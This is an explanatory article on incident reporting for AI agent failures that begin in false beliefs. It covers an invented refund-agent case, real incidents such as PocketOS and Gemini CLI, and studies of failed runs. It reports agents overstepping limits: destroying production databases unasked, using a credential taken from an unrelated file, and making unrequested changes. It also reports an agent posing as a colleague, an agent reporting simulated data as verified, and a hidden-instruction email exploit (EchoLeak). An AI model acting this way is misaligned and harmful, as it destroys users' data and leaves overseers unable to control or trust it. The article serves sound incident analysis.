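# Incident reporting for AI agent failures that begin in a false belief

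## What does it mean for an agent's failure to begin in a belief?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. The tools might be a web browser, a code editor, or a shop's order database and payment system. Most current agents are built around a large language model. More ordinary software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and stores its state. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use, and the developer is the organisation that built the model.

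Incident reporting is the practice of recording harmful events and close calls in a standard form, so that people can find the causes and prevent a repeat. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems for it. The practice is still new for AI agents, and one difficulty is that an agent can do harm in two different ways. It can execute a task badly, for instance by deleting the wrong file because of a mistyped path, or it can execute the task well but act on a false belief about the situation.

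Researchers who study human error draw a similar distinction, which comes mostly from the psychologist James Reason. As *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* (2024) summarises it, slips and lapses are failures to store or execute an adequate plan, while mistakes arise in choosing the goal or the means. Medicine uses the plainer labels "error of execution" and "error of planning", which *What do family physicians consider an error?* traces to a report by the US Institute of Medicine.

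An AI agent makes an upstream error when it holds a false or unsupported belief, or fails to recognise that it should ask a person, and this shapes a later action. The term is narrower than Reason's "mistake" because it excludes wrong choices made on adequate information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) puts those choices in a separate category.

### The agent's cycle

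*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides an agent's work into four functions and classifies its errors by the same four. The agent first observes an input, such as a user's message, a document or the output of a tool. It then works out what its inputs mean for the task and how they relate to one another. Next, it chooses a course of action. Finally, it acts, usually through a tool call, and the result becomes input for the next round.

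Each function works on what the one before it produced, so a later function can work correctly on a false belief from an earlier one. Wang and colleagues write, "A valid tool call can be the wrong action." Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that customers may return goods for 30 days. Given that belief, refunding a purchase on day 20 is the right decision, and the agent can issue a well-formed payment request. The payment system checks the request's format and credentials, but it has no copy of the returns policy to check against.

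In an example from Ezell and colleagues, a coding assistant has to add payments to a web application through Stripe, a payments service. It misunderstands what a subscription plan involves and so leaves out the code to bill customers again each month. The code it does write may run without any error messages.

Repetition makes the problem worse because the agent's own notes and results feed into later rounds. A guess from step 3 can look like any other recorded fact by step 30.

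Safety engineers saw this pattern in software long before language models. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method, describes every controller, human or automated, as acting on a "process model", meaning its internal beliefs about the thing it controls. Feedback updates these beliefs. If the feedback is wrong, late or missing, a controller may believe a car is in Park when it is in Reverse, and will then issue commands that would have been fine in Park.

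Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, illustrates this kind of failure with NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. When the legs unfolded during the descent, sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration and sent a momentary signal to the computer. The computer interpreted this as a landing and shut down the engines, and the lander hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour. On Thomas's account, no component failed, and shutting down the engines would have been correct if the lander had been on the ground.

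The lander sent no telemetry during its descent, so NASA's release, which SpaceNews carried in 2000, gives the false touchdown signal only as the most probable cause. A component can also work as designed and still be badly designed. Young, who presented the findings, blamed inadequate software design and testing, in remarks that Spaceflight Now reported. The false belief explains the shutdown, but the computer's design allowed it to form that belief from one spurious signal.

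### An invented example: the refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. Version 3 of the shop's policy allowed refunds within 30 days of delivery. On 1 June the shop replaced it with version 4, which allows 14 days and applies to every request made from that date. The agent still reads version 3. A separate rule requires human approval for any refund above $250.

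On 21 June a customer asks to return an order that arrived on 1 June. The order contains two items at $240 each, for a total of $480. The agent reads version 3, counts 20 days and concludes that the order qualifies. It assumes, without checking, that the $250 limit applies to each item, when it applies to the whole refund. Since $240 is below $250, the agent refunds the $480 without asking anyone.

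Under version 4, the window had closed on 15 June, and the sum was nearly twice the limit. Yet every tool call succeeded, and the arithmetic was right. The action log shows a policy lookup that returned a policy, an order lookup that returned an order, and a payment that went through.

This one run contains all three classes of upstream error that matter for incident reporting:

- Stale guidance is a document, memory or instruction that was once valid, is so no longer, and that the agent followed as if it were current. Version 3 of the policy is the example.
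- A wrong assumption is a false belief that the agent adopted without checking, although it could have checked. The agent made one when it applied the limit item by item.
- A missed escalation is a point at which a stated rule or evident uncertainty called for a human decision and the agent went on without one, as it did with the $480.

The classes can overlap, so explicit tests are needed to tell them apart. Here the wrong assumption caused the missed escalation, which kept the case from the one person who might have looked at the delivery date and noticed that the agent was using an old policy.

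### What "belief" means for a machine

Ascribing beliefs to AI systems risks anthropomorphism. Philosophers usually treat belief as an attitude towards the truth of a proposition, but they disagree about what having that attitude consists in, and no theory is generally accepted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes two of the camps. Representationalists explain belief in terms of internal mental representations, while dispositionalists define it by how it corresponds to behaviour.

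Something close to the dispositionalist view of belief is enough for incident reporting. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) suggests that to believe a proposition is, characteristically, to be disposed to reason and act in ways that would be rational if it were true. The paper acknowledges that belief is tricky to define and leaves open whether "belief-like states" would be the better term for machines.

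For an investigator, a belief can be a proposition that the agent treats as true in its plan, text or actions. Refunding an order on day 20 makes sense if the refund window is 30 days but not if it is 14, so the investigator may write "the agent believed the window was 30 days". This wording does not imply that the agent has inner experience. Ezell and colleagues make the same caveat about their own scheme. They treat cognitive errors as "an analytic category", a source of hypotheses about observable flaws in behaviour, and the term does not imply a human-like mind.

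In a recorded run that Wang and colleagues discuss, we can tell what an agent was treating as true without a theory of machine minds. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, addressed to Alex, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. It was treating it as true that Alex had received the question, although two of the observations in the run contained evidence to the contrary.

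The agent's written reasoning often makes a false belief easier to identify, since the agent may have stated it explicitly. But this evidence is imperfect because, as Ezell and colleagues caution, what a model writes does not always match the reasoning that produced its action. An entry in an incident report that begins "the agent believed" is therefore a hypothesis and should include the evidence for it.

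### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers already have words for the distance between a cause and its visible effect. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, use three:

- A failure is an event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a later failure.
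- A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. It is dormant until it produces one, and active when it does.

In the shop's case, the fault is the superseded policy file that the agent could still read. The fault lay dormant from 1 June until the agent read the file and came to believe in a 30-day window. That belief was the error, and the payment on 21 June was the failure. In this vocabulary, a false belief is an error, a piece of incorrect state that has not yet affected anyone outside the system.

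Many errors never cause a failure. Suppose another customer had asked on 10 June to return a $100 order, also delivered on 1 June. The agent would have held the same false belief, but the refund would have been correct, because nine days is within the limit under either version. A deployer who examines only failures would never discover the false belief in this case.

Wang and colleagues apply these definitions to language-model agents and point out where they fit poorly. A conventional integrity check can show that a stored file is uncorrupted. But an uncorrupted file, such as version 3 of the policy, may still mislead an agent, because whether its contents are right depends on their meaning and origin.

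The word "adjudged" implies that somebody has to decide where to stop tracing causes back. The fault could be the old file, the employee who left it in place, or a harness that never compares version numbers. Avižienis and colleagues also allow that a service can fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. If the shop's rule for the approval limit said only "refunds above $250", some of the fault may lie in that wording. Even after the agent's belief is found to be false, somebody still has to decide who should have prevented it.

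### Incident, hazard and near miss

A failure is a matter of service, and it may hurt nobody. Regulators and public databases care about harm. The definitions that many of them build on come from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, in a paper by Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident, which may be one event or several, occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes at least one of these kinds of harm, directly or indirectly:

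- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The companion term, AI hazard, covers events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to such an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses them to sort news reports.

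A mistaken refund of $480 qualifies as an incident under Perset and Aranda's basic definition, which sets no minimum loss. They count financial harm as harm to property and explicitly include agentic systems. A "serious" incident requires serious harm, which a $480 loss is not, but they note that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. If an agent had applied the old policy to every request for three weeks, the errors might amount to a serious incident. The definition covers "use" as well as "malfunction", so the refund qualifies even though all the shop's software was working.

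A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or a safeguard. If a clerk in the shop's accounts department had noticed the $480 payment and stopped it, the case would be a near miss. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. Hazards also include circumstances, so the old policy file is arguably a hazard even on a day when no customer writes in.

The two versions of the story, with the clerk and without, differ only in what happens after the agent reads the file and makes its assumption about the limit. The stopped payment is therefore as useful as the completed one for learning how the agent came to be wrong, and it costs much less.

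### What the action leaves out

Suppose the shop's report reads, "On 21 June the agent refunded $480 outside the returns window and without approval." The report is accurate, but the shop still does not know what to fix. The missing approval alone could have several explanations. The agent may have read the approval limit as applying to each item, in which case a clearer rule would help. It may never have seen the limit. Or it may have read the rule correctly and gone ahead anyway, which would be much more worrying. That failure would not involve a false belief about the limit, and a clearer rule would not prevent it.

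Ezell and colleagues find the same ambiguity in EchoLeak, a real vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. An outsider cannot tell from the public advisories whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say that to find out, investigators would need the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Microsoft's defences.

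So a useful report has to record not only the action but also what the agent believed, why it believed it, and what could have corrected it. The agent believed the returns window was 30 days because it relied on version 3, although version 4 had been in force for 20 days. It also believed the approval limit applied per item, but this was only a guess, and asking a member of staff would have corrected it.

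The easiest thing to forget to record is what could have corrected the belief. Wang and colleagues give this a separate field in their analysis of failed runs, noting whether anything in the run contradicted the error and whether any agent acted on the contradiction. If version 4 never reached the refund agent, the shop should fix its document store, but if the agent received both versions and followed the older one, fixing the store may not be enough.

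## Which real incidents began this way?

Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 fit the pattern and have enough public detail to examine. Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, overwrote a user's files after it mistook a failed command for a successful one. At PocketOS, a small software company, a coding agent deleted the production database after guessing that the deletion would affect only a test environment. At Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Two more database losses look similar, though outsiders know less about what those agents believed.

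These five cases are weak evidence. They are too few to give a rate, and all of them come from software work, mostly deletions that the owner noticed at once. An agent that applied an old refund policy unnoticed for three weeks would be much less likely to make the news. The people who reported the incidents also have something at stake, because they lost the data, ran the service that failed, or sold a product involved in the failure. Of the three main cases, only the Gemini CLI one has a public log that is supposed to be complete.

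### Gemini CLI, July 2025

Gemini CLI is a command-line agent that takes typed requests and runs commands on the user's computer. Anuraag Gupta was trying it in July 2025. According to a Mashable report in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware and not a developer.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there instead. Its command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

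The agent's only apparent basis for believing that the new folder existed was that it had issued the command to create it. Listing the contents of the parent folder would have shown that the new folder was missing.

The agent then moved the files one after another, which would have done what Gupta wanted if the folder had existed. But when the destination of a move does not exist, Windows can treat its name as a new name for the file. The first file then takes that name, and each later file replaces the one before it. This would explain the result in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, where the moves overwrote all but one of the files. Attempts to reverse the moves reportedly failed.

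We know about the case because Gupta described it on the project's GitHub page and attached a text file of the session. The file comes from the person who lost the data, and Daniel Atherton, who edited the database entry, calls it a "purported" record. Still, an outsider can use a log like this to look for the step where the agent went wrong.

It could also help settle who should fix what. If the harness returned an error message to the agent, the agent overlooked evidence in its own input. If it returned nothing, or something that looked like success, much of the fault lies in the harness. It isn't clear from the database summary which of these happened.

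Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an upstream error. One false belief led to the whole loss, and every later command would have been reasonable if that belief had been true.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account of the company's accident a day later, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

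On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI code editor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working as an agent on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program to act on an account. It found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

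Several things went wrong here, and only one of them was a false belief on the agent's part.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the target only as a production volume. Neither he nor Crane explains how the agent came to choose that volume. It may have mistaken a production volume for a staging one, or it may have correctly identified a shared volume and misunderstood what deleting it would do. A deployer would want to know which of these errors occurred.

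The agent also wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments. Crane quotes one relevant warning, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". In a Railway support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee quotes another from the API documentation: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." Both warnings concern permanence, while the agent's mistake was about which environment the deletion would affect. Reading them would have shown the agent how much damage a wrong guess could do, but it would still have needed to look up the volume to find out whether its guess was wrong.

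Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, and it did not ask before deleting the database. It later wrote that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution, and it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request. The rule did not literally cover this deletion, because git is a tool for tracking versions of code and the agent had sent its request to a cloud provider. The agent argued that the rule applied all the more strongly because deleting a database is worse than anything one can do in git. That seems like common sense, but a deployer who wants an agent to stop before deleting a database would do better to make that an explicit rule.

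PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that the company had no idea the token could also delete volumes, and would never have stored it if it had known. So the people at PocketOS also held a false belief, and it mattered as much as the agent's. Crane blames Railway and says every token on the platform has full powers. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that Railway offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A suitably limited token might have stopped this deletion without correcting the agent's belief.

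One could also reasonably object to counting this as a case of false belief. Even if the guess had been right, the agent would have destroyed something without being asked, using a credential it had taken from an unrelated file. The false belief explains why the deletion reached customers' data, but not why the agent chose to delete anything. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) mentions both PocketOS and a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 cases in six months of AI systems taking covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. PocketOS is to some extent both a false-belief failure and an unrequested action, so a report that recorded only the wrong guess would leave out the agent's overreach.

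On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms, which were his customers, reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. His most recent usable backup at that point was three months old.

The data later came back, so anyone who relies only on Crane's first post will overstate the permanent loss. Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters, and Abdelwahab reports that the company used its own means to recover the database in full. Sarah Bedell of Railway told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought somebody was already working on the ticket. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still lists "significant data loss", attributes the deletion to the agent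 "misinterpreting a routine task", and leaves out the guess about the test environment.

Railway could have learned about part of the problem earlier. Customers had 48 hours to undo deletions made through its dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect at once. The customer in the support thread had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and the employee replied that the recovery period did not apply to API deletions. Abdelwahab writes that Railway added the same delay to the API in the week of his post about PocketOS.

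The deletion is well established, since Crane and Abdelwahab print the same command despite their opposed interests. Crane accuses Railway of negligence and has contacted lawyers, while Abdelwahab is defending his employer and recommending its products. The evidence for the agent's belief is much weaker, because it consists of what the agent wrote afterward in reply to an angry user's question. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to take such details with a grain of salt for this reason. Whether later explanations count as evidence at all is a separate question. Neither post includes the agent's trace from before the deletion, which might show whether it ever considered the production database.

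### Two similar database losses

Chandler also describes an accident at DataTalks.Club, whose founder, Alexey Grigorev, published the details in March 2026. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a new website on infrastructure that it shared with the club's course platform. The agent created duplicates by mistake and, while trying to delete them, deleted the platform's whole production database. Amazon's cloud division, which hosted the database, restored it within 24 hours after Grigorev upgraded to a faster support plan.

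The agent may have mistaken the production system for part of the duplicates, but this is a guess based on its action. It could have issued the same command for another reason, such as misunderstanding how much the command would remove.

Grigorev's account is unusual because he takes much of the blame himself. He writes that he "over-relied on the AI agent" to run Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure, and that he had delegated the decisions that were his last safety layer. His remedies were more backups, daily tests that they can be restored, and protection against deletion. None of these requires changing the agent or knowing what it believed.

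Grigorev told Fortune (2026) that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes. Fortune also reports that Claude Code lets users choose which actions need their permission, and that some programmers prefer fewer interruptions to save time. An investigator who asks why an agent did not consult anyone should check its settings before blaming its judgement, because the deployer may have told it not to ask.

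A more recent case suggests that models newer than those of early 2026 still confuse test and production systems. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab in July, reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only some of the data. The headline quotes the agent's admission of guilt, which was much of the story's appeal, as it was at PocketOS. Journalists probably cover cases with a confession more readily, so confessions may be much rarer than the press coverage suggests.

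### Amazon, March 2026

In the Amazon case, a person took the harmful action. Amazon said in a public statement that an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Similarly, the shop's refund agent might have told a clerk that the returns window was 30 days, and the clerk might have made the payment. The engineer could, at least in principle, have questioned the advice. But the false belief seems to have come through the tool, and a record that began with the engineer's action would leave out the wiki.

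The statement is too short to show what the tool got wrong. The tool may have repeated an instruction from the wiki page that was once correct, but "inferred" could also mean that it drew a conclusion that was never on the page. Amazon does not say what the advice was, whether a current page existed, or whether the engineer could see where the advice had come from. People outside the company therefore cannot tell what evidence was available.

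It is unclear whether the tool was an agent. Roytburg (2026), in the Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, quotes the company as saying that "an agent" inferred the advice, but the wording in the statement on Amazon's site is "an AI tool".

The result was an outage on Amazon's shopping site or app, but Amazon does not say which outage it was. According to Roytburg, the site had four high-severity incidents in one week. The worst lasted about six hours and left shoppers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous software deployment and did not connect it to the wiki in its statement.

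Amazon published the statement to rebut reporting by the Financial Times, which gave AI a larger role. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* drew on a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. It also listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established" among the contributing factors. Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the note, somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

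Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. The Financial Times reported that, in response to the incidents, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirement.

Part of the disagreement may come from counting different things. Amazon's figure of one covers only the outages reviewed at the meeting, which all happened within about a week, while the briefing note described a trend over several months. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than "AI-written code", because it might include changes an engineer made on an AI tool's advice. Neither difference explains why the line was deleted. Somebody may have removed it because it was wrong or because it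 was embarrassing, and the public evidence does not show which.

In its statement, Amazon describes the cause of the wiki incident as "unrelated to AI" and blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too widely. But it also says that it has updated its internal guidance. If the outdated wiki contributed to the error, that update made sense, and an investigator who stopped at "user error" would have had no reason to recommend it.

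The Financial Times also reported an earlier incident at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, in which an agent did act directly. In December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A tool that customers use to calculate their costs was down for 13 hours. Amazon called this an "extremely limited event" that affected one service in parts of mainland China. Kiro may have believed that the environment was safe to delete, or it may have known the risk and gone ahead. The published account describes only the action, so we can't tell whether the incident began in a false belief.

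## How often do agent failures start with a false belief?

Under a strict definition, about four in ten failed runs began with a false or unsupported belief in each of two recent studies of agents on test tasks. Looser definitions raise the share to 58% in one study and 75% in the other. Researchers who have studied agents in ordinary use counted other things, so there is no good estimate of how common these failures are in deployment.

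### Root causes in 1,184 failed coding runs

In the larger study, *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined coding agents that work at the command line. They took their tasks from Terminal-Bench, where an agent has to bring a computer into a required state and an automatic test checks only the result. They combined seven models with three harnesses to make 21 systems, and kept 89 tasks on which they could compare all of them. This gave 1,794 complete runs, of which 1,184 failed.

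For each failed run, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an analysis, then two people independently read the whole run and settled the labels. Their agreement on root causes had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high for this kind of judgement, but both people worked from the same draft, which may have pushed them towards the same answer.

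The labels describe what triggered the "decisive error", meaning the error that determined the eventual failure:

| Group | Type of error | What happened | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | The agent acted on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect | It ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading | It misinterpreted a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
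| | Ignored signal | It continued despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| | Premature action | It acted before basic verification | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | It lacked knowledge of the domain, tool or programming interface | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation | It chose a reasonable strategy and failed to carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | Something external stopped it | 8.8% |
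| | Other | None of the above | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues call an error "epistemic" when the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted information that it needed and that was already available. Epistemic errors were the largest group in each of the 21 systems, with shares from 44% to 80%.

In one false-premise case, an agent had to create a shared folder with particular access rights. It began its command with sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found". This meant only that the program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command would create the folder and, only if that succeeded, use sudo again. The same error came back, so the folder probably existed. The agent nevertheless created the folder somewhere else and set up the access rights there.

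Not every error in the epistemic group is a false belief. An agent that neglects a stated requirement may have understood the task but failed to follow the instruction. Excluding these errors lowers the share to 43%. However, some of the knowledge gaps probably involved false beliefs about how a tool works. The agent at PocketOS guessed wrongly about what a deletion would affect. One annotator might call that a false premise, because the agent could have looked up the volume, and another might call it a knowledge gap.

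### How long the error stays hidden

Zhao and colleagues also marked three points in each failed run:

- The decisive error came at step 7 in the median run.
- Lock-in, the point after which the agent never got back on course, came at about step 12.
- The first visible sign that something was wrong came at about step 16.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came in roughly the first quarter of the run. Lock-in describes what happened, but a better agent might have recovered from the same position.

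When Zhao and colleagues measured each run separately, the median run stayed recoverable for one step after the decisive error. The gap of about five steps between the medians is therefore misleading. In 39% of runs the decisive error left no room for recovery, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. They also report a delay of about ten steps between the decisive error and the first visible sign. That figure needs similar caution because it also comes from comparing medians, and the median for the first sign excludes runs that never showed one.

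Some individual delays were long. One agent had to find a code repository, move into it and build a website there. At step 2 its command to change directory failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked, much as Gemini CLI did with its missing folder. By step 6 it was committed to working in the wrong directory. It kept writing pages until step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository and a tool reported that there was no repository there.

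In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had human annotators mark the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, judging each step only on what the agent knew at the time. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Invalid actions were the most common type of mistake, but they were mostly consequences of an earlier one. The mistakes that started a failure were typically errors of reasoning and planning. These findings support looking for a failure's cause in earlier steps, but reasoning and planning errors include more than false beliefs, so the study doesn't show how often failures start with a false belief.

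Rahman and colleagues also found that the environment made a large difference. Software agents often overlooked their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because failed tests and error messages corrected them. Computer-use agents more often noticed a mistake but stayed stuck because they lacked such feedback. The shop's refund agent would have had even less feedback, since its payment system could not check refunds against the policy. The error could stay hidden until somebody looked at the accounts.

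### Evidence that the agents did not use

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. For each run, they looked for the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. In the runs where they could measure it, this error came a median of 18% of the way through. The median distance from there to the symptom, which they define as the wrong final answer or the end of the run, was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run. The longest was 126 steps. The symptom in this sense usually comes later than the first visible sign that Zhao and colleagues looked for.

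In 71 of the 95 runs, the first thing to go wrong was "task and knowledge state", a category that covers an agent's goals, plans, evidence, summaries and memory. This is where the 75% figure comes from. The category is too broad to be a count of false beliefs, because it includes bad plans even if every fact in them is true.

When the same runs are sorted by kind of error, the largest group, 40 runs, began with a wrong decision made on adequate information. Another 25 began with a fabrication: an agent asserted something it had never observed, or gave a tool a placeholder such as "path_to_local_copy" as if it were a real file. In 10 runs, an agent misread or dropped an observation. Fabrications and misreadings are the clearest cases of false or unsupported belief, and make up 37% of the runs. The remaining 20 began with faults in coordination, tools, the task description or the environment.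 Some of these also produced false beliefs, for instance when a manager agent passed its team a garbled version of the question.

Part of the gap between 37% and the 58% in the coding study comes from differences in how the researchers classified failures. If an agent reads a requirement and then makes a plan that leaves it out, Zhao and colleagues would call the failure epistemic, because the agent had the information and neglected it. Wang and colleagues would probably call it a decision failure, because the information was adequate and the choice was wrong.

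For every kind of error, the run usually contained evidence against it. Wang and colleagues found such evidence before the failure in 68 runs (72%), but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence reached an agent that never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Together, these 60 runs are the 88% of the 68 in which, according to the study, nobody acted on the evidence.

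An annotator who knows that a run failed will spot contradictions more easily than the agent did. The study also has no successful runs for comparison, so it can't show how often agents ignore a stray contradiction and turn out to be right. Zhao and colleagues did compare successful and failed runs in their coding study. Error signals appeared about equally often in both, in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But agents responded to at least one signal before lock-in in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

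Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, for all the annotation and report no check by human annotators. They say the kind of error was the hardest thing to label, and they would not be surprised if a human check changed some of those labels. For 88 of the runs, people had already marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The step where Claude placed the start of the failure was within one step of that mark in 59% of these runs, and when the two differed, Claude's was usually earlier. This comparison gives some support to Claude's labels for when failures began, but it did not test how Claude divided errors into decisions and fabrications.

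Some of these failures also had causes outside the agents' beliefs. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 runs by one system, Magentic-One, about half of them in their sample. In 26 of the 58, a content filter had blocked the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Someone reading only that answer might conclude that an agent had a false belief.

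### Why replanning kept the false belief

Somebody or something flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and there was a response in 34. Usually the agents retried the step or made a new plan. The response removed part of the error in four runs and all of it in none.

According to Wang and colleagues, this happens because a new plan does not correct the false belief. When a coordinating agent notices that the team is stuck in a loop and asks for a different approach, the team changes its next action but still works from the same recorded facts, including the false one. The new action therefore runs into the same difficulty, and the loop returns in another form. If the shop's payment system had rejected the $480 refund for a technical reason, the refund agent might have offered store credit instead, still believing that the customer had 30 days.

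Going back to an earlier state has a similar weakness. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 others the agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule.

The zero is partly due to which runs were studied. Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, and a run in which a response removed the whole error would have been more likely to succeed and so be left out. Agents can recover from errors. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful coding runs had included at least one error, and that a successful recovery took a median of five steps. Many of those errors would count as near misses if they happened at work.

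### Which controls might have helped

For each run, the annotating model also judged which controls would have seen the error and been in a position to act on it. More than one control could qualify. Wang and colleagues report these totals:

| Control | Runs it would have reached (of 95) | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
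| Task contract that fixes goal and scope at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance on stored facts | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Policy enforced while the agent runs | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Protocol for coordination between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
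| Separation of information flows | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Provenance, a record of where a piece of information came from, was most often the direct remedy because a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected most of the fabrications. Restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 runs, but checkpoints still do badly, probably because they do not detect errors. Someone has to know that an error occurred, and when, before returning to an earlier state can help.

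These are a model's judgements about what might have worked, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The top row in particular depends on a good judge, because a judge that could read the evidence might still miss the error. A live monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested on coding runs caught fewer than a third of those that went on to fail.

### Agents at work

The largest production study comes from Meta. Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, examined a coding assistant that thousands of the company's developers use. They read hundreds of runs that users had marked "Dislike", drew up categories of misbehaviour, and had a language model look for them in about 42,900 runs from five weeks of ordinary use. The model found at least one in 29.2% of runs:

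- The agent did not follow instructions in 15.95%.
- It repeatedly failed to use a tool correctly in 14.02%.
- It made changes nobody had requested in 6.62%.
- It got stuck in a loop in 5.21%.

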